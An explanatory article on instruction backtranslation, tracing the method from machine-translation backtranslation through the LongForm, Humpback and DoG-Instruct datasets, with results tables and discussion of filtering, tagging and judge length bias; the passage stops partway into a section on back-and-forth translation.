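# Instruction backtranslation: inferring prompts for existing human-written outputs

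## What instruction backtranslation is, and its origin in machine translation (2015 to 2022)

Instruction backtranslation is a way of making training data for language models. A model is given a text that a person has already written, and it writes a request that the text could have answered. The request and text are then used as an example to train a model in the usual direction, from request to text.

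Suppose a cooking blog contains this passage:

> My grandmother made this every Sunday in November, and the kitchen windows ran with steam. Soften three leeks slowly in butter for a good fifteen minutes. Add two potatoes, cut small, and a litre of stock, and leave it alone until the potatoes fall apart. Don't blend it, because she would never have forgiven that.

Given a passage about making leek and potato soup, a model might write the request "How do I make leek and potato soup?" The passage is the *output*, the request is the *inferred instruction*, and the two form a *pair*. The *backward model*, or *labeller*, writes requests from outputs. The *forward model*, which developers want to improve, writes outputs from requests. The process usually starts with *seed data*, a small set of pairs in which people wrote both halves.

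Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They took the idea from machine translation, where researchers had for years been generating the missing half of a sentence pair.

### Why requests are the scarce half

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering requests. Developers usually address this with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they collect requests x with good answers y and train the model further to give each answer a higher probability. Training lowers the loss −log p_θ(y | x), where θ is the model's weights and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, word by word, after reading the request. Li and colleagues compute the loss only on the words of the output, so the model reads x but learns to write only y. Most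 of the argument for instruction backtranslation depends on this asymmetry.

People publish plenty of good outputs, such as recipes, repair guides, essays and obituaries, and much of this writing is careful work. They hardly ever publish a matching request, mostly because nobody made one. The cook above, for example, wrote for whoever came by. Paying people to write both requests and outputs works, but Li and colleagues note that high-quality annotation is hard to scale. A cheaper method is *distillation*, in which developers collect requests and train a new model on another model's answers to them. The new model then learns to produce machine-written text. In instruction backtranslation, a model writes the requests instead, and the new model learns to produce the human-written outputs.

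### Backtranslation in machine translation

Translation has the same imbalance. A system that translates English into German learns from sentences that exist in both languages, which are far scarcer than sentences in German alone. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs and 160 million German news sentences without a translation. They trained a German-to-English system on the real pairs and used it to translate 3.6 million of the German sentences into English. They then trained the English-to-German system on a mix of the real pairs and these synthetic ones, in which only the English was machine-generated.

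Backtranslation raised a single system's score on a 2015 news test from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how far a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference translation. Researchers had used the technique since at least 2009 in older phrase-based systems, where it mainly helped to adapt a system to a subject area. It helped neural systems considerably more.

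Sennrich and colleagues also tried leaving the English side empty, with a dummy word where the source sentence should be. That gained only 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU, and when they raised the share of such examples the network began to unlearn its dependence on the source. Even a poor machine-made source therefore carries something the model needs. How good it has to be is a separate matter, and they tested that too, by translating the same German text back with systems of different quality:

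| Source of the English side | Quality of the German-to-English system (2015 test) | Final English-to-German system, 2014 test | Final system, 2015 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No back-translation | – | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| Baseline system, quick decoding | 22.3 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Baseline system, careful search | 25.0 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| System itself trained with synthetic data | 28.3 | 23.9 | 26.6 |

The best and worst back-translation models (later called labellers) differed by 6 BLEU, but the systems trained on their output differed by only 0.6 or 0.7. Adding any back-translations at all improved the final system four times as much as replacing the worse ones with better ones.

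Mistakes in the synthetic English do less harm than mistakes in the German, because the model learns to write whatever is in the German, including its mistakes. When the English contains a mistake, the forward model learns to produce good German from odd English, which seldom matters because users mostly type ordinary English. For this reason, Sennrich and colleagues expected their method to tolerate noise better than self-training, in which a system learns from its own outputs.

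Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, compared backtranslation with forward translation for French to English. The backtranslation system was trained on extra pairs of real English and machine-translated French, and the forward translation system on extra pairs of real French and machine-translated English. Four native English speakers rated fluency from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced each sentence. On the two halves of the test set, the backtranslation system scored 4.05 and 4.10, the baseline with no extra data 3.87 and 3.96, and the forward translation system 3.60 and 3.7. Forward translation thus reduced fluency below the baseline, and it was also more sensitive than backtranslation to the quality of the system that generated the synthetic data.

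Their BLEU scores are more mixed. Standard test sets combine sentences originally written in French with English sentences that a person translated into French. Backtranslation raised the score a lot on the sentences of English origin, from 45.3 to 50.5 on the 2011 test, but on those of French origin the score fell below the baseline in every year tested. Much of the BLEU gain from backtranslation thus seems to come from references that are themselves natural text in the target language, which is what the method adds to training. The fluency advantage held for sentences of both origins, though the annotators agreed with one another only weakly (a kappa of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fluency is also the gain one would most want to carry over to open-ended writing.

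Errors on the input side still do some harm. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a German sentence about competing ideas of fairness came back in English with the words "Mr President" added at the front. The German is still a good sentence, but it is a wrong translation of that English, and training on the pair makes a forward model slightly more likely to skip part of its input.

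### Likely sources, varied sources and tags

A labeller can write the most probable source sentence it can find, usually with beam search, or it can draw one at random from its probability distribution. Beam search makes fewer mistakes, but it makes the same choices every time. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) shows three beam translations of an Icelandic sentence about a plan to found a large state. They differ only in whether the plan is for "the establishment of", "the creation of" or "establishing" it. Three random draws for the same sentence vary widely, and one begins "The Germz governmentregluru has committed suicide".

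Edunov and colleagues found that synthetic source sentences produced by random sampling trained a better translation system than the tidier ones produced by beam search. They added 24 million synthetic pairs to about 5 million real ones for English to German. Beam search raised the average score from 31.00 to 31.78 BLEU, and random sampling raised it to 33.51. Beam outputs that had been damaged by deleting words, blanking words and shuffling neighbouring words raised it to 33.43. The researchers also used a simple language model to measure perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable. It was 75 for the human source sentences, 72 for the beam outputs, 500 for the sampled ones and 2,824 for the damaged ones. They suggested that beam outputs are too regular to provide much training signal, while varied sources make the forward model's task harder and help it handle more kinds of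 input.

That held only when the labeller was already decent. When Edunov and colleagues cut the real data to 80,000 pairs, the labeller's score dropped to 13.5 BLEU, and beam search worked better. They also tested how close synthetic sources come to real ones. Starting from 640,000 real pairs, they added the same German sentences with either their real English sources or machine-translated English. The machine-translated English gave 83% of the gain from real English on news and 67% on a mixed test set.

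Sampling has not always beaten beam search. In a controlled German-to-English comparison in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Graça, Kim and colleagues, 2019), plain sampling scored 30.4, slightly below beam search at 30.9. Sampling restricted to reasonably probable words scored 31.1, level with beam search or a little ahead. Using the true source sentences gave 32.6.

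Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, offered a different explanation of why the damaged sources had done so well. Perhaps the damage served as a label, one that let the model tell synthetic sources from real ones and treat them separately. They first damaged the source side of all their *real* pairs, so that the model never saw a well-formed English sentence in training, and lost only 2.5 BLEU on a 2017 test. Shuffling and dropping words evidently destroys little of the information. Then they left the back-translations intact and put a single reserved token in front of each one. With 24 million synthetic pairs, average scores for English to German were:

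- 32.05 with real pairs only
- 33.12 with plain back-translations added
- 34.70 with damaged ones
- 34.83 with tagged ones

In another run, Caswell and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by damaging the real sources as well, so that damage no longer distinguished them from the back-translated ones. Most of the benefit vanished (32.07), and adding the tag restored a good part of it (33.53). In English to French, plain back-translations lowered a strong system's score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged ones raised it to 34.1, although they ran each set-up only once and suspected that something in their configuration was suboptimal.

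They also put the tag on ordinary test sentences, which marked them to the model as synthetic. Scores fell by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the translations shared more words with their sources (10.7% against 8.9%), much like the back-translated data. So the model had learned the patterns of the synthetic pairs and associated them with the tag. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) interprets the tag a little differently, as a rough marker of pairs whose target side is original text rather than a translation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a large multilingual system with separate tags for different kinds of extra data, and its experiments suggest that identifying the kind helps more than only marking the data as synthetic. Li and colleagues later adapted tagging to instruction data.

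### Where the analogy weakens

A translation keeps nearly all the content of its source. A German sentence may have dozens of acceptable English versions, but they all mean about the same thing, and a bilingual reader can check any of them against the original, clause by clause, to find what is missing or invented.

A request contains only a small part of the information in its answer. "How do I make leek and potato soup?" doesn't include the passage's three leeks, fifteen minutes, grandmother or blender. The same passage could also answer many other requests, such as "Write a short, nostalgic recipe for an autumn soup" or "What did your family eat on Sundays?" Thousands of other texts could answer the soup question, and most of them would be nothing like this passage.

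Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, give some idea of how much a request leaves out. They took existing requests with their answers and had a language model list further conditions that each answer already met, such as those on length, format and style. They then added these conditions to the requests and left the answers unchanged. The conditions were of over 100 types, and the finished dataset of 13,500 examples has an average of 7.1 added conditions per request.

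The text being translated nearly determines what a translation labeller should write, whereas an instruction labeller has to choose how much of the output to mention. The robustness result in the table above comes from translation, where even a back-translation of middling quality determines most of the German sentence. An excellent inferred instruction may specify almost nothing about its output beyond the topic, so the forward model has to supply the rest.

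### What training on inferred instructions teaches

Cotterell and Kreutzer (2018), in *Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep*, treat backtranslation as inferring an unobserved cause. We observe the sentence y but not the source x that produced it, and the backward model gives a distribution q(x | y) over possible sources. Graça and colleagues write the training loss in the same terms. The argument applies unchanged to instructions, with y as the existing text and x as the missing instruction.

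Let documents come from a distribution p(y), and let the labeller write instruction x for document y with probability q(x | y). The pairs in the training set then follow the joint distribution p(y) q(x | y), and the average loss, leaving aside adjustments for length, is

L(θ) = − Σ_y p(y) Σ_x q(x | y) log p_θ(y | x)

Now collect the terms that share an instruction x. For each x, the model sees a certain mixture of documents, and it gets the lowest loss when its own probabilities equal the proportions in that mixture. With enough data and capacity, the forward model therefore learns

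p(y | x) = p(y) q(x | y) / Σ_y′ p(y′) q(x | y′)

This is Bayes' rule, with the document collection as the prior and the labeller as the likelihood. Given a request, the model writes each kind of document in proportion to how common it was in the collection multiplied by how often the labeller gave it that request. If the labeller gives every document the same instruction, q drops out and the model reproduces p(y). Sennrich and colleagues tested this case in their dummy-source experiment, and the translation system drifted towards ignoring its input.

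If a collection of soup recipes is 80% chatty blog posts and 20% terse lists of steps, and a labeller writes "give me a recipe" for all of them, a forward model trained on these pairs will answer that request chattily 80% of the time. The model learns a default style that nobody chose, even though the prompt accurately describes every text.

If the labeller instead mentions the chatty style for three quarters of the blog posts ("give me a chatty recipe, with some family history"), 60 of every 100 recipes are paired with the chatty request. The plain request keeps the other 20 blog posts and the 20 terse recipes, so it gets a chatty answer 50% of the time. If the labeller mentioned the style for nine in ten blog posts, the figure would be 8 out of 28, or about 29%. The documents are the same in all three cases, and the model's default changes only because the labeller mentions the style more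 or less often.

The same formula applies to labelling mistakes. Suppose the labeller writes "a short recipe, please" for every terse recipe and, by mistake, for 5% of the blog posts. Then 4 blog posts and 20 terse recipes share that instruction, so someone who asks for a short recipe gets a chatty one a sixth of the time. The 5% error rate becomes a 17% failure rate because blog posts are so common. A garbled instruction does much less damage if no user would ever type it, since it pairs the document with an input the model won't receive in use. This may partly explain why translation systems tolerate badly damaged sources.

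In this picture, a tag is an extra piece of x. The model learns one mixture for tagged requests and another for untagged ones. If a developer omits the tag when using the model, its outputs follow the patterns of the untagged data, as Caswell and colleagues found.

For the forward model to give people what they want, the labeller's q(x | y) would have to resemble the way real people ask for such texts, a condition Graça and colleagues draw from their version of the loss. The prior p(y) would also have to resemble the answers people hope for. News translation comes fairly close to meeting this second condition, because newspaper German is roughly what a user of a news translator wants to read. Web text is less like the answers people want from an assistant.

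The formula describes a limit that real training does not reach. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already favours some outputs, and a model that always returns its most probable answer will exaggerate whichever style is in the majority. A closer match to the true q also does not guarantee a better system. When Graça and colleagues removed a training setting that flattens the labeller's probabilities, the sampled sources were almost exactly as varied as human ones (a translation entropy of 2.93 against 2.91, compared with 2.60 for beam search). Systems trained on those samples still scored below systems trained on beam-search output.

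### What "known by construction" means

In a pair made this way, the output is *known by construction*. A person wrote the text for their own reasons before the labeller read it, so a mistake in the inferred instruction cannot change it. The term describes only where the text came from, and the text may still be a poor answer to the inferred instruction.

A known output can still be a poor answer to the prompt paired with it. The leek passage answers "How do I make leek and potato soup?" fairly well, although it doesn't say how much butter to use. It is a poor answer to "Write a clear recipe for a beginner." Even when the text fits the prompt well, it is only one of many acceptable answers, unlike the answer key of an arithmetic test. A new soup recipe that differs from it in every line may be just as good or better, which complicates the later attempts to use a known text to score plans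 and new writing.

Li and colleagues state that their method assumes that some text on the web would be an ideal answer to some requests, and that a model can predict those requests well enough for the pairs to be worth training on. Starting from human-written text makes the first assumption more plausible when the documents are carefully chosen, but the second still depends entirely on the model that predicts the requests.

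## 2023: the first datasets of human text with inferred instructions

Two research groups used the idea to make general instruction data in 2023, about four months apart. Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *LongForm*, used an existing instruction-following model to write the requests and did not filter them. Li and colleagues trained their own request-writing model on a few thousand human-made pairs, then discarded more than 90% of the pairs it produced. The two papers share an author, Timo Schick, but reach different conclusions about whether unfiltered pairs are useful.

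### LongForm

Köksal and colleagues called their method *reverse instructions*. They began with 15,000 English texts, 10,000 from C4 (a very large collection of web pages) and 5,000 from Wikipedia. C4 contains a lot of junk, so they considered only pages whose links had at least three upvotes on Reddit. They then grouped those pages into 10,000 clusters by content and took the page nearest the centre of each cluster, because news stories might otherwise have dominated the sample. From each Wikipedia article they took the first paragraph or two. The web texts average 408 words and the Wikipedia texts 57.

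The labeller was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. For half the texts, Köksal and colleagues showed it the text as an "output" and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" They asked for an informal message to a chatbot for another 30%, and for a search-engine query for the remaining 20%. They also added a line about length to 30% of the requests, such as "Respond briefly" or a target number of words. For a web text by someone who loves pizza rolls dipped in ranch dressing, the labeller produced the request "Describe your favorite snack food."

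Another 12,739 examples, which needed no labeller, came from Stack Exchange questions and answers, WikiHow guides, and older language-processing tasks with fairly long outputs, such as summaries, emails and poems. The finished dataset has 27,739 examples, 54% of them made with reverse instructions.

Köksal and colleagues fine-tuned three models on this data and tested them on kinds of writing it did not include: recipes for a given list of ingredients, long answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and short stories for prompts from another. They took 250 prompts of each kind and scored the outputs with METEOR, which measures overlap in wording with a human reference text and gives some credit for synonyms. The main comparison was Alpaca, which has the same base model as the best LongForm model (Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) but was fine-tuned on data in which both the requests and the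 answers were machine-written.

| Model | Recipes | Long answers | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, no instruction training | 18.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Alpaca (LLaMA 7B) | 19.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| LongForm, T5 3B | 20.2 | 18.3 | 10.6 |
| LongForm, OPT 6.7B | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| LongForm, LLaMA 7B | 21.7 | 18.6 | 18.9 |

The LLaMA version beat Alpaca on all three tasks, by 35% on average. The other two versions each lost to Alpaca on one task.

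To see which part of the data was responsible, Köksal and colleagues trained LLaMA on different subsets. Training on the language-processing tasks alone gave an average score of 13.6 across the three kinds of writing. Adding the Stack Exchange and WikiHow examples, which had human-written questions, raised it to 18.6. Adding the reverse-instruction examples instead raised it to 19.9, and adding both gave 19.7. Machine-written requests for human text worked at least as well as human questions with human answers, but the comparison is uneven because there were more than twice as many reverse-instruction examples.

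METEOR is a poor measure of a story, because a very good story may share few words with the Reddit story it is compared with. It probably also favoured LongForm, because the reference texts and most of LongForm's training outputs are human writing from the web, whereas Alpaca was trained on machine-written outputs. Bogoychev and Sennrich had found much the same advantage in translation. METEOR also penalises missing reference wording more than superfluous output, which helps models that write at length. In the sample stories that Köksal and colleagues print, Alpaca's is 85 words long and LongForm's is 205.

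A later revision of the LongForm paper repeated the test with newer base models, comparing LongForm with FLAN, a large collection of reformatted language-processing tasks. LongForm's average lead was 10.6 points with LLaMA, 6.0 with Llama 2 and 3.1 with Mistral. The lead shrank as the base models improved, mostly because the models trained on FLAN got better at these tasks.

Köksal and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 of the texts with their inferred instructions, and the workers judged 97 of the instructions relevant. But an instruction can be relevant and still match little of its text. One short text confirms that Scotland exists, then discusses the writer's mangling of the word "Ypres" and ends with a list of video-game tags. Its instruction, "Can you tell me if Scotland exists?", covers only the opening. In another pair, the instruction is a one-line question about what Disney's streaming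 service means for Netflix, and the answer is an entire news report, including the reporter's contact details. Köksal and colleagues attribute most of the failures they found to texts that are too detailed for their instructions, and they warn that models trained on such pairs may give long responses to simple questions.

The trained model also learned conventions of web pages that no request had mentioned. When asked for a dialogue between two characters from the sitcom *Friends*, it wrote one and then added a season number, an episode number and a title, as a fan-site transcript might.

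### How Humpback works

Li and colleagues, a team at Meta, wanted to do without a stronger model. They regard LongForm's use of text-davinci-003 as a form of distillation, since an already trained model supplies half of each pair. In their own method, every model starts from the same base LLaMA:

1. They took 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations in which people wrote both sides. They used only opening exchanges in English whose answers human raters had ranked highest.
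2. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, so that it read the answer and learned to write the request. This was the backward model.
3. They cut 502,133 passages out of ClueWeb, a research collection of web pages. Each passage is the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. They removed passages with repetitive sentences and those whose heading was empty, entirely in capitals or a piece of navigation text such as "free newsletter".
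4. The backward model wrote a request for each passage.
5. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 seed pairs in the usual direction. They then prompted this first forward model, M0, to rate every web pair from 1 to 5, with a short explanation before each score.
6. They trained a second forward model, M1, on the seed pairs together with the web pairs that M0 had rated highest.
7. M1 rated all the web pairs again, and they trained a third model on the seed pairs and M1's selection. The third model is *Humpback*.

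The backward model writes its requests only once, so the second round changes which pairs the researchers select but not the pairs themselves.

Li and colleagues added the rating step because the method's two assumptions, about suitable web text and predictable requests, do not hold for every passage. One of their sample passages describes the diamond cuts popular in Art Deco jewellery, and the backward model gave it a fitting request: "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For another passage, a sports-coaching company's description of its own programmes, the model wrote a request in the voice of the company's owner, asking what to include in materials for parents. That request fits less well, because the passage reads more like the materials than like advice about them.

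### What the ratings select for

Li and colleagues kept the 41,821 pairs in the top category (a score of 4.5 or more), about 8% of the total. A threshold of 4 would have kept 195,043, or 39%.

The rating prompt describes each score in some detail, and a high score requires more than good writing. An answer gets a 5 if it is "a perfect answer from an AI Assistant". It gets a 3 if it is helpful and complete but reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page, for example because it contains personal experience or opinion. The description of a 1 also mentions answers written from another person's perspective, such as blog posts. The leek and potato soup passage could hardly score above 3, however well written, because it includes personal details such as the grandmother and the steamed-up windows.

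So the filter favours human text that already looks like an AI assistant wrote it. That was reasonable for Li and colleagues, since they were building an assistant. But to the extent the filter works, it removes first-person voice and opinion, which is a drawback for anyone who wants human-written outputs to make a model write more like a person.

Selection also favored shorter requests. They averaged 352 characters across all the web pairs but only 115 in the top category, compared with 148 in the seed data. The passages hardly changed in length, going from an average of 1,722 characters to 1,663. A typical selected pair therefore has about 14 characters of output for every character of instruction, so the forward model has to supply even more of the content and style than with the unfiltered pairs. However, short requests may well be closer to what people type.

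### The scores of 2023

Li and colleagues evaluated the finished model with AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with text-davinci-003's and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer.

| Model | Training examples | Win rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70% |
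| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.80% |
| Humpback 65B | 45,000 | 83.71% |
| Humpback 70B (on Llama 2) | 45,000 | 87.94% |
| Vicuna 33B (distilled) | 140,000 | 88.99% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 5.7 million | 92.66% |
| GPT-4 | – | 95.28% |

LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples that researchers had chosen or written by hand. Guanaco was trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, about three times as many as Humpback used from the same source. Humpback's lead over Guanaco suggests that the web pairs contributed something that extra Open Assistant data did not, though the two models differ in other ways too. A fairer baseline would be LLaMA 65B trained on the 3,200 seed pairs alone. The leaderboard table omits that model, but Li and colleagues compare it with Humpback separately. They describe the seed-only model as already strong and report that adding the web pairs improved it further.

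Among models built on the first LLaMA, Humpback outperforms all others that don't rely on distillation. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that this is true of every LLaMA-based model, but they first made that claim in August 2023, when their results table had no models built on Llama 2. The later version of the paper adds them, and Llama 2 Chat beats the Humpback model built on the same base by nearly five points. Humpback's result is still impressive given that it used about 3,000 human-annotated examples, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on 1.4 million.

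They also measured how quickly each dataset improves a model as it grows. They trained LLaMA 7B on between 100 and 51,200 examples from each of several sources and fitted the curve

w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. A larger α means that the model gains more each time the data doubles. Humpback's data had an α of 6.95, compared with 5.69 for WizardLM, the best of the distilled datasets, 4.43 for Open Assistant and 2.86 for LIMA.

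Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4. Li and colleagues selected 29 crowdworkers from about 1,000 applicants, mainly for how often they agreed with the research team on test examples. The workers saw pairs of answers in random order and preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco and text-davinci-003. They also preferred it to Claude, although Claude's win rate on the GPT-4 leaderboard (88.39%) is higher than Humpback 65B's.

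### Unfiltered pairs, filtered pairs and seed data

In their most useful experiments, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method. They used the 7B model for these and reported most of the results as curves.

Adding more unfiltered web pairs to the training data did not improve the model's win rate, and in some runs it made the model worse. Adding more filtered pairs steadily improved the model. The formula for what a forward model learns gives a possible reason. More unfiltered data brings the model closer to the mixture of texts that the backward model attached to each kind of request. If that mixture is mostly blog excerpts and company brochures, learning it more accurately does not make the model a better assistant.

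This seems to contradict LongForm, where unfiltered pairs clearly helped. Li and colleagues say that training directly on such data, as Köksal and colleagues had done, gave poor results, but they tested this with their own passages and requests, not the LongForm dataset. Köksal and colleagues chose their texts with some care and used a labeller that OpenAI had already trained on a lot of human data. They also always mixed the pairs with other data and scored overlap with human writing, whereas Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which answer was better. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither paper tests them separately.

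The experiments also don't show how much of the problem came from bad instructions. Li and colleagues attribute it to both the mixed quality of web text and noise in the instructions. Their method gives each pair a single score, which can be low because of either a bad passage or a bad instruction. Separating the two causes would require keeping the passages fixed and improving only the instructions.

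The second result is that filtered web pairs alone did not beat seed data alone, but training on both gave a large improvement over either. Seed pairs made up only about 7% of the final training set, so a small amount of data evidently had a large effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed pairs show the model what an assistant's answer should look like, while the web pairs broaden the range of requests and content. That seems plausible, and it fits the test, since some of AlpacaEval's prompts come from Open Assistant, the source of the seed pairs.

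### An inaccurate selector that still helped

One author labelled 250 web pairs by hand and judged 50 (20%) to be good. Li and colleagues then checked how well different models picked out those 50. Precision is the share of a model's picks that were good, and recall is the share of the good pairs that it picked. For the last column, they trained LLaMA 7B on 100 examples from each model's selection.

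| Selector | Precision | Recall | Win rate after training on 100 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (seed data only) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.71% |
| M1 (after one round) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.70% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.04% |

M0 picked about 10 of the 250 pairs, and four or five of those were good. M1 picked about 42, of which 22 were good. The second round mainly helped the model find far more of the good pairs, while the share of its picks that were good rose only slightly.

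M1 made the final selection. If it was as precise on the full collection as on the hand-labelled sample, the author would have rejected around 20,000 of Humpback's 41,821 web pairs. The true figure may be higher, because M1 picked 17% of the sample but only 8% of the full collection, which suggests that good pairs were rarer in the collection.

Training on this selection still helped, probably because 52% of M1's picks were good, compared with the 20% expected from picking pairs at random. A rejected pair may also be only slightly flawed, such as a sound explanation with a stray mention of the author's blog. Li and colleagues take the table as evidence that better selectors lead to better models. The win rates do rise with selector quality, but each has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the gap between M0 and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

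### Tags

Li and colleagues adapted tagging from translation by adding a sentence to each training example. Seed pairs were tagged "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." and web pairs were tagged "Answer with knowledge from web search." The win rate was 59.96% without any tags and 66.47% when the model was trained with tags and given both sentences at the time of use.

The assistant tag alone gave 62.69%, about the same as using no tag after tagged training (62.70%), although the mixture account predicts that it should work best because it marks the data closest to what users want. The combination did better, even though the model had never seen the two sentences together in training. These figures have standard errors of about 3 points, so the benefit of tags is likely but not certain, and the ranking of the different ways to use them is even less certain. On 30 sensitive prompts, the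 assistant tag tended to produce safer answers.

### GPT-4 as the judge

In AlpacaEval's tests of GPT-4 as a judge, it agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single human rater did (65.7%). However, a rule that always picks the longer answer would have agreed with them 62.2% of the time. GPT-4 chose the longer answer in 68% of cases where the difference in length was noticeable, and it chose the answer with a list in 69% of cases where only one had a list. AlpacaEval's developers also found that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content, including factual accuracy.

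This matters for Humpback because its selected web passages are about 55% longer than the seed answers. A model trained on them may well write longer answers, and some of its gain over the seed model could come from length alone. Li and colleagues give a list of ten science-fiction books as one example of improved advice. The seed model gave titles and authors, while Humpback added a sentence on each book. That is arguably more useful, but a judge that prefers longer answers would also reward it for its length.

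The paper's example of improved mathematical reasoning is worse, because both models get it wrong. The task is to find the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course, in 20 minutes and then 25. He covers six miles in 45 minutes, so the correct answer is 8 miles per hour. The seed model left out the second lap and answered 4. Humpback used the right distance but mishandled the units and answered 13.33.

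AlpacaEval's developers have since replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and added a statistical correction for length. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, Llama 2 Chat 70B, which had won 92.66% of comparisons in 2023, won 13.9% on the new version in July 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for length and formatting that changed the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Developers also now usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a 2023 win rate is weak evidence of how much the same pairs would improve a current model.

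### How much of this concerns writing

To see where the web pairs helped, Li and colleagues looked for prompts on which Humpback beat text-davinci-003 but the seed model did not. They found 41 such prompts among 251. Fifteen asked for information, 15 for advice and two for recipes, and three were reasoning problems. Only six were writing tasks, and the one printed in the paper asks for an email confirming a meeting. The count leaves out prompts on which the seed model won and Humpback lost, so it doesn't show the net gain for any category.

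The web pairs contained little imaginative writing. Their most common requests were for articles, recipes, descriptions and the like, whereas requests for stories, scripts and essays were more typical of the seed data. LongForm tested stories directly, but with a measure that doesn't distinguish good stories from bad ones. Neither paper therefore shows that inferred instructions for human text make a model better at writing fiction or essays.

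Li and colleagues report that Humpback does badly when a request specifies an unusual format. It could not draw a cat in text characters, write a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y, or put a phone call from the film *Taken* into Old English. They propose using more web text, or more of the rarer kinds. Ordinary prose under a web heading seldom has an unusual format, and the short requests that survived the filter left little room for detailed conditions. Qi and colleagues later addressed the lack of detailed conditions by adding them. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) takes a different approach to the web text. It keeps Humpback's labelling and filtering steps, then has a model rewrite the passages.

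## 2023 to 2026: keeping the human text or rewriting it

Humpback's filter discarded more than 90% of its web pairs, and many of the rejected passages were probably good writing that didn't read like an assistant's answer. Rather than discard such passages, a developer can have a model rewrite them into better answers to their inferred instructions. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the data.

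The argument for keeping human text is that it contains facts, subjects and ways of writing that a model would not come up with by itself, but it may need rewriting because nobody wrote those web pages to answer the labeller's question. For example, a web page about leek and potato soup may include a description of the kitchen's steamed-up windows. Someone who asks how to make the soup needs only the quantities and timings, while someone who wants a piece of food writing would keep the description and might not need the timings.

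### DoG-Instruct

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for rewriting in *DoG-Instruct*. They gave two reasons why an accurate document can still be a bad answer. First, some of it may be irrelevant to the instruction, and simple rules often can't remove that part because it is mixed in with the rest. In one of their examples, a passage about research on aliens includes sentences meant only to create tension. Second, many documents are subjective, and Chen and colleagues wanted the objective tone of an assistant.

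Chen and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 as an *instruction wrapper*, a model that reads a document and writes both the instruction and the answer. They took 2,998 instruction-answer pairs from the Alpaca dataset, had GPT-4 blend each pair into one continuous document, and trained the model to recover the pair from the document. GPT-4 made another 306 training examples from real documents.

The wrapper then processed 20,000 passages from sources including Wikipedia, WikiHow, court opinions and GitHub. Chen and colleagues removed pairs that shared too few words with their documents, leaving 12,426 pairs. In a typical answer, between 94% and 98% of the distinct words also occur in the document, depending on the source. So the wrapper seems to have selected and trimmed existing text more than it added new text, although this measure ignores word order and gives common words like "the" the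 same weight as any other.

To test the data, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several datasets in turn and measured each model's win rate on the 2023 version of AlpacaEval:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate | Average length of the model's answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongForm | 23,700 | 11.7% | 268 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 15.3% | 271 |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 52,000 | 44.5% | 653 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70,000 | 48.3% | 669 |
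| Humpback (unofficial copy) | 18,000 | 41.0% | 755 |
| DoG-Instruct | 12,400 | 53.1% | 1,149 |

Win rates rise with answer length, except for the Humpback copy. This version of the test did not correct for length, so it is hard to tell how much of DoG-Instruct's 12-point lead over Humpback comes from better data.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the wrapper with plain instruction backtranslation on the same documents, and the win rate fell to 5.9%. But the Humpback copy, which also pairs unaltered text with inferred instructions, scored 41.0%. Choosing and filtering the passages evidently matters a great deal, so 5.9% is a poor estimate of the win rate possible with well-chosen human text.

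The better evidence for rewriting comes from a small manual check. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 pairs from each dataset and recorded, without using a judge model, whether the answer followed the instruction. It did in 96% of the DoG-Instruct pairs, 76% of the LongForm pairs and 48% of those from the Humpback copy. The gap between 96% and 48% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Back-and-forth translation

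In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues split the wrapper's single step into two. A labeller model first infers an instruction from the unaltered text, and another model then rewrites the text to answer it.

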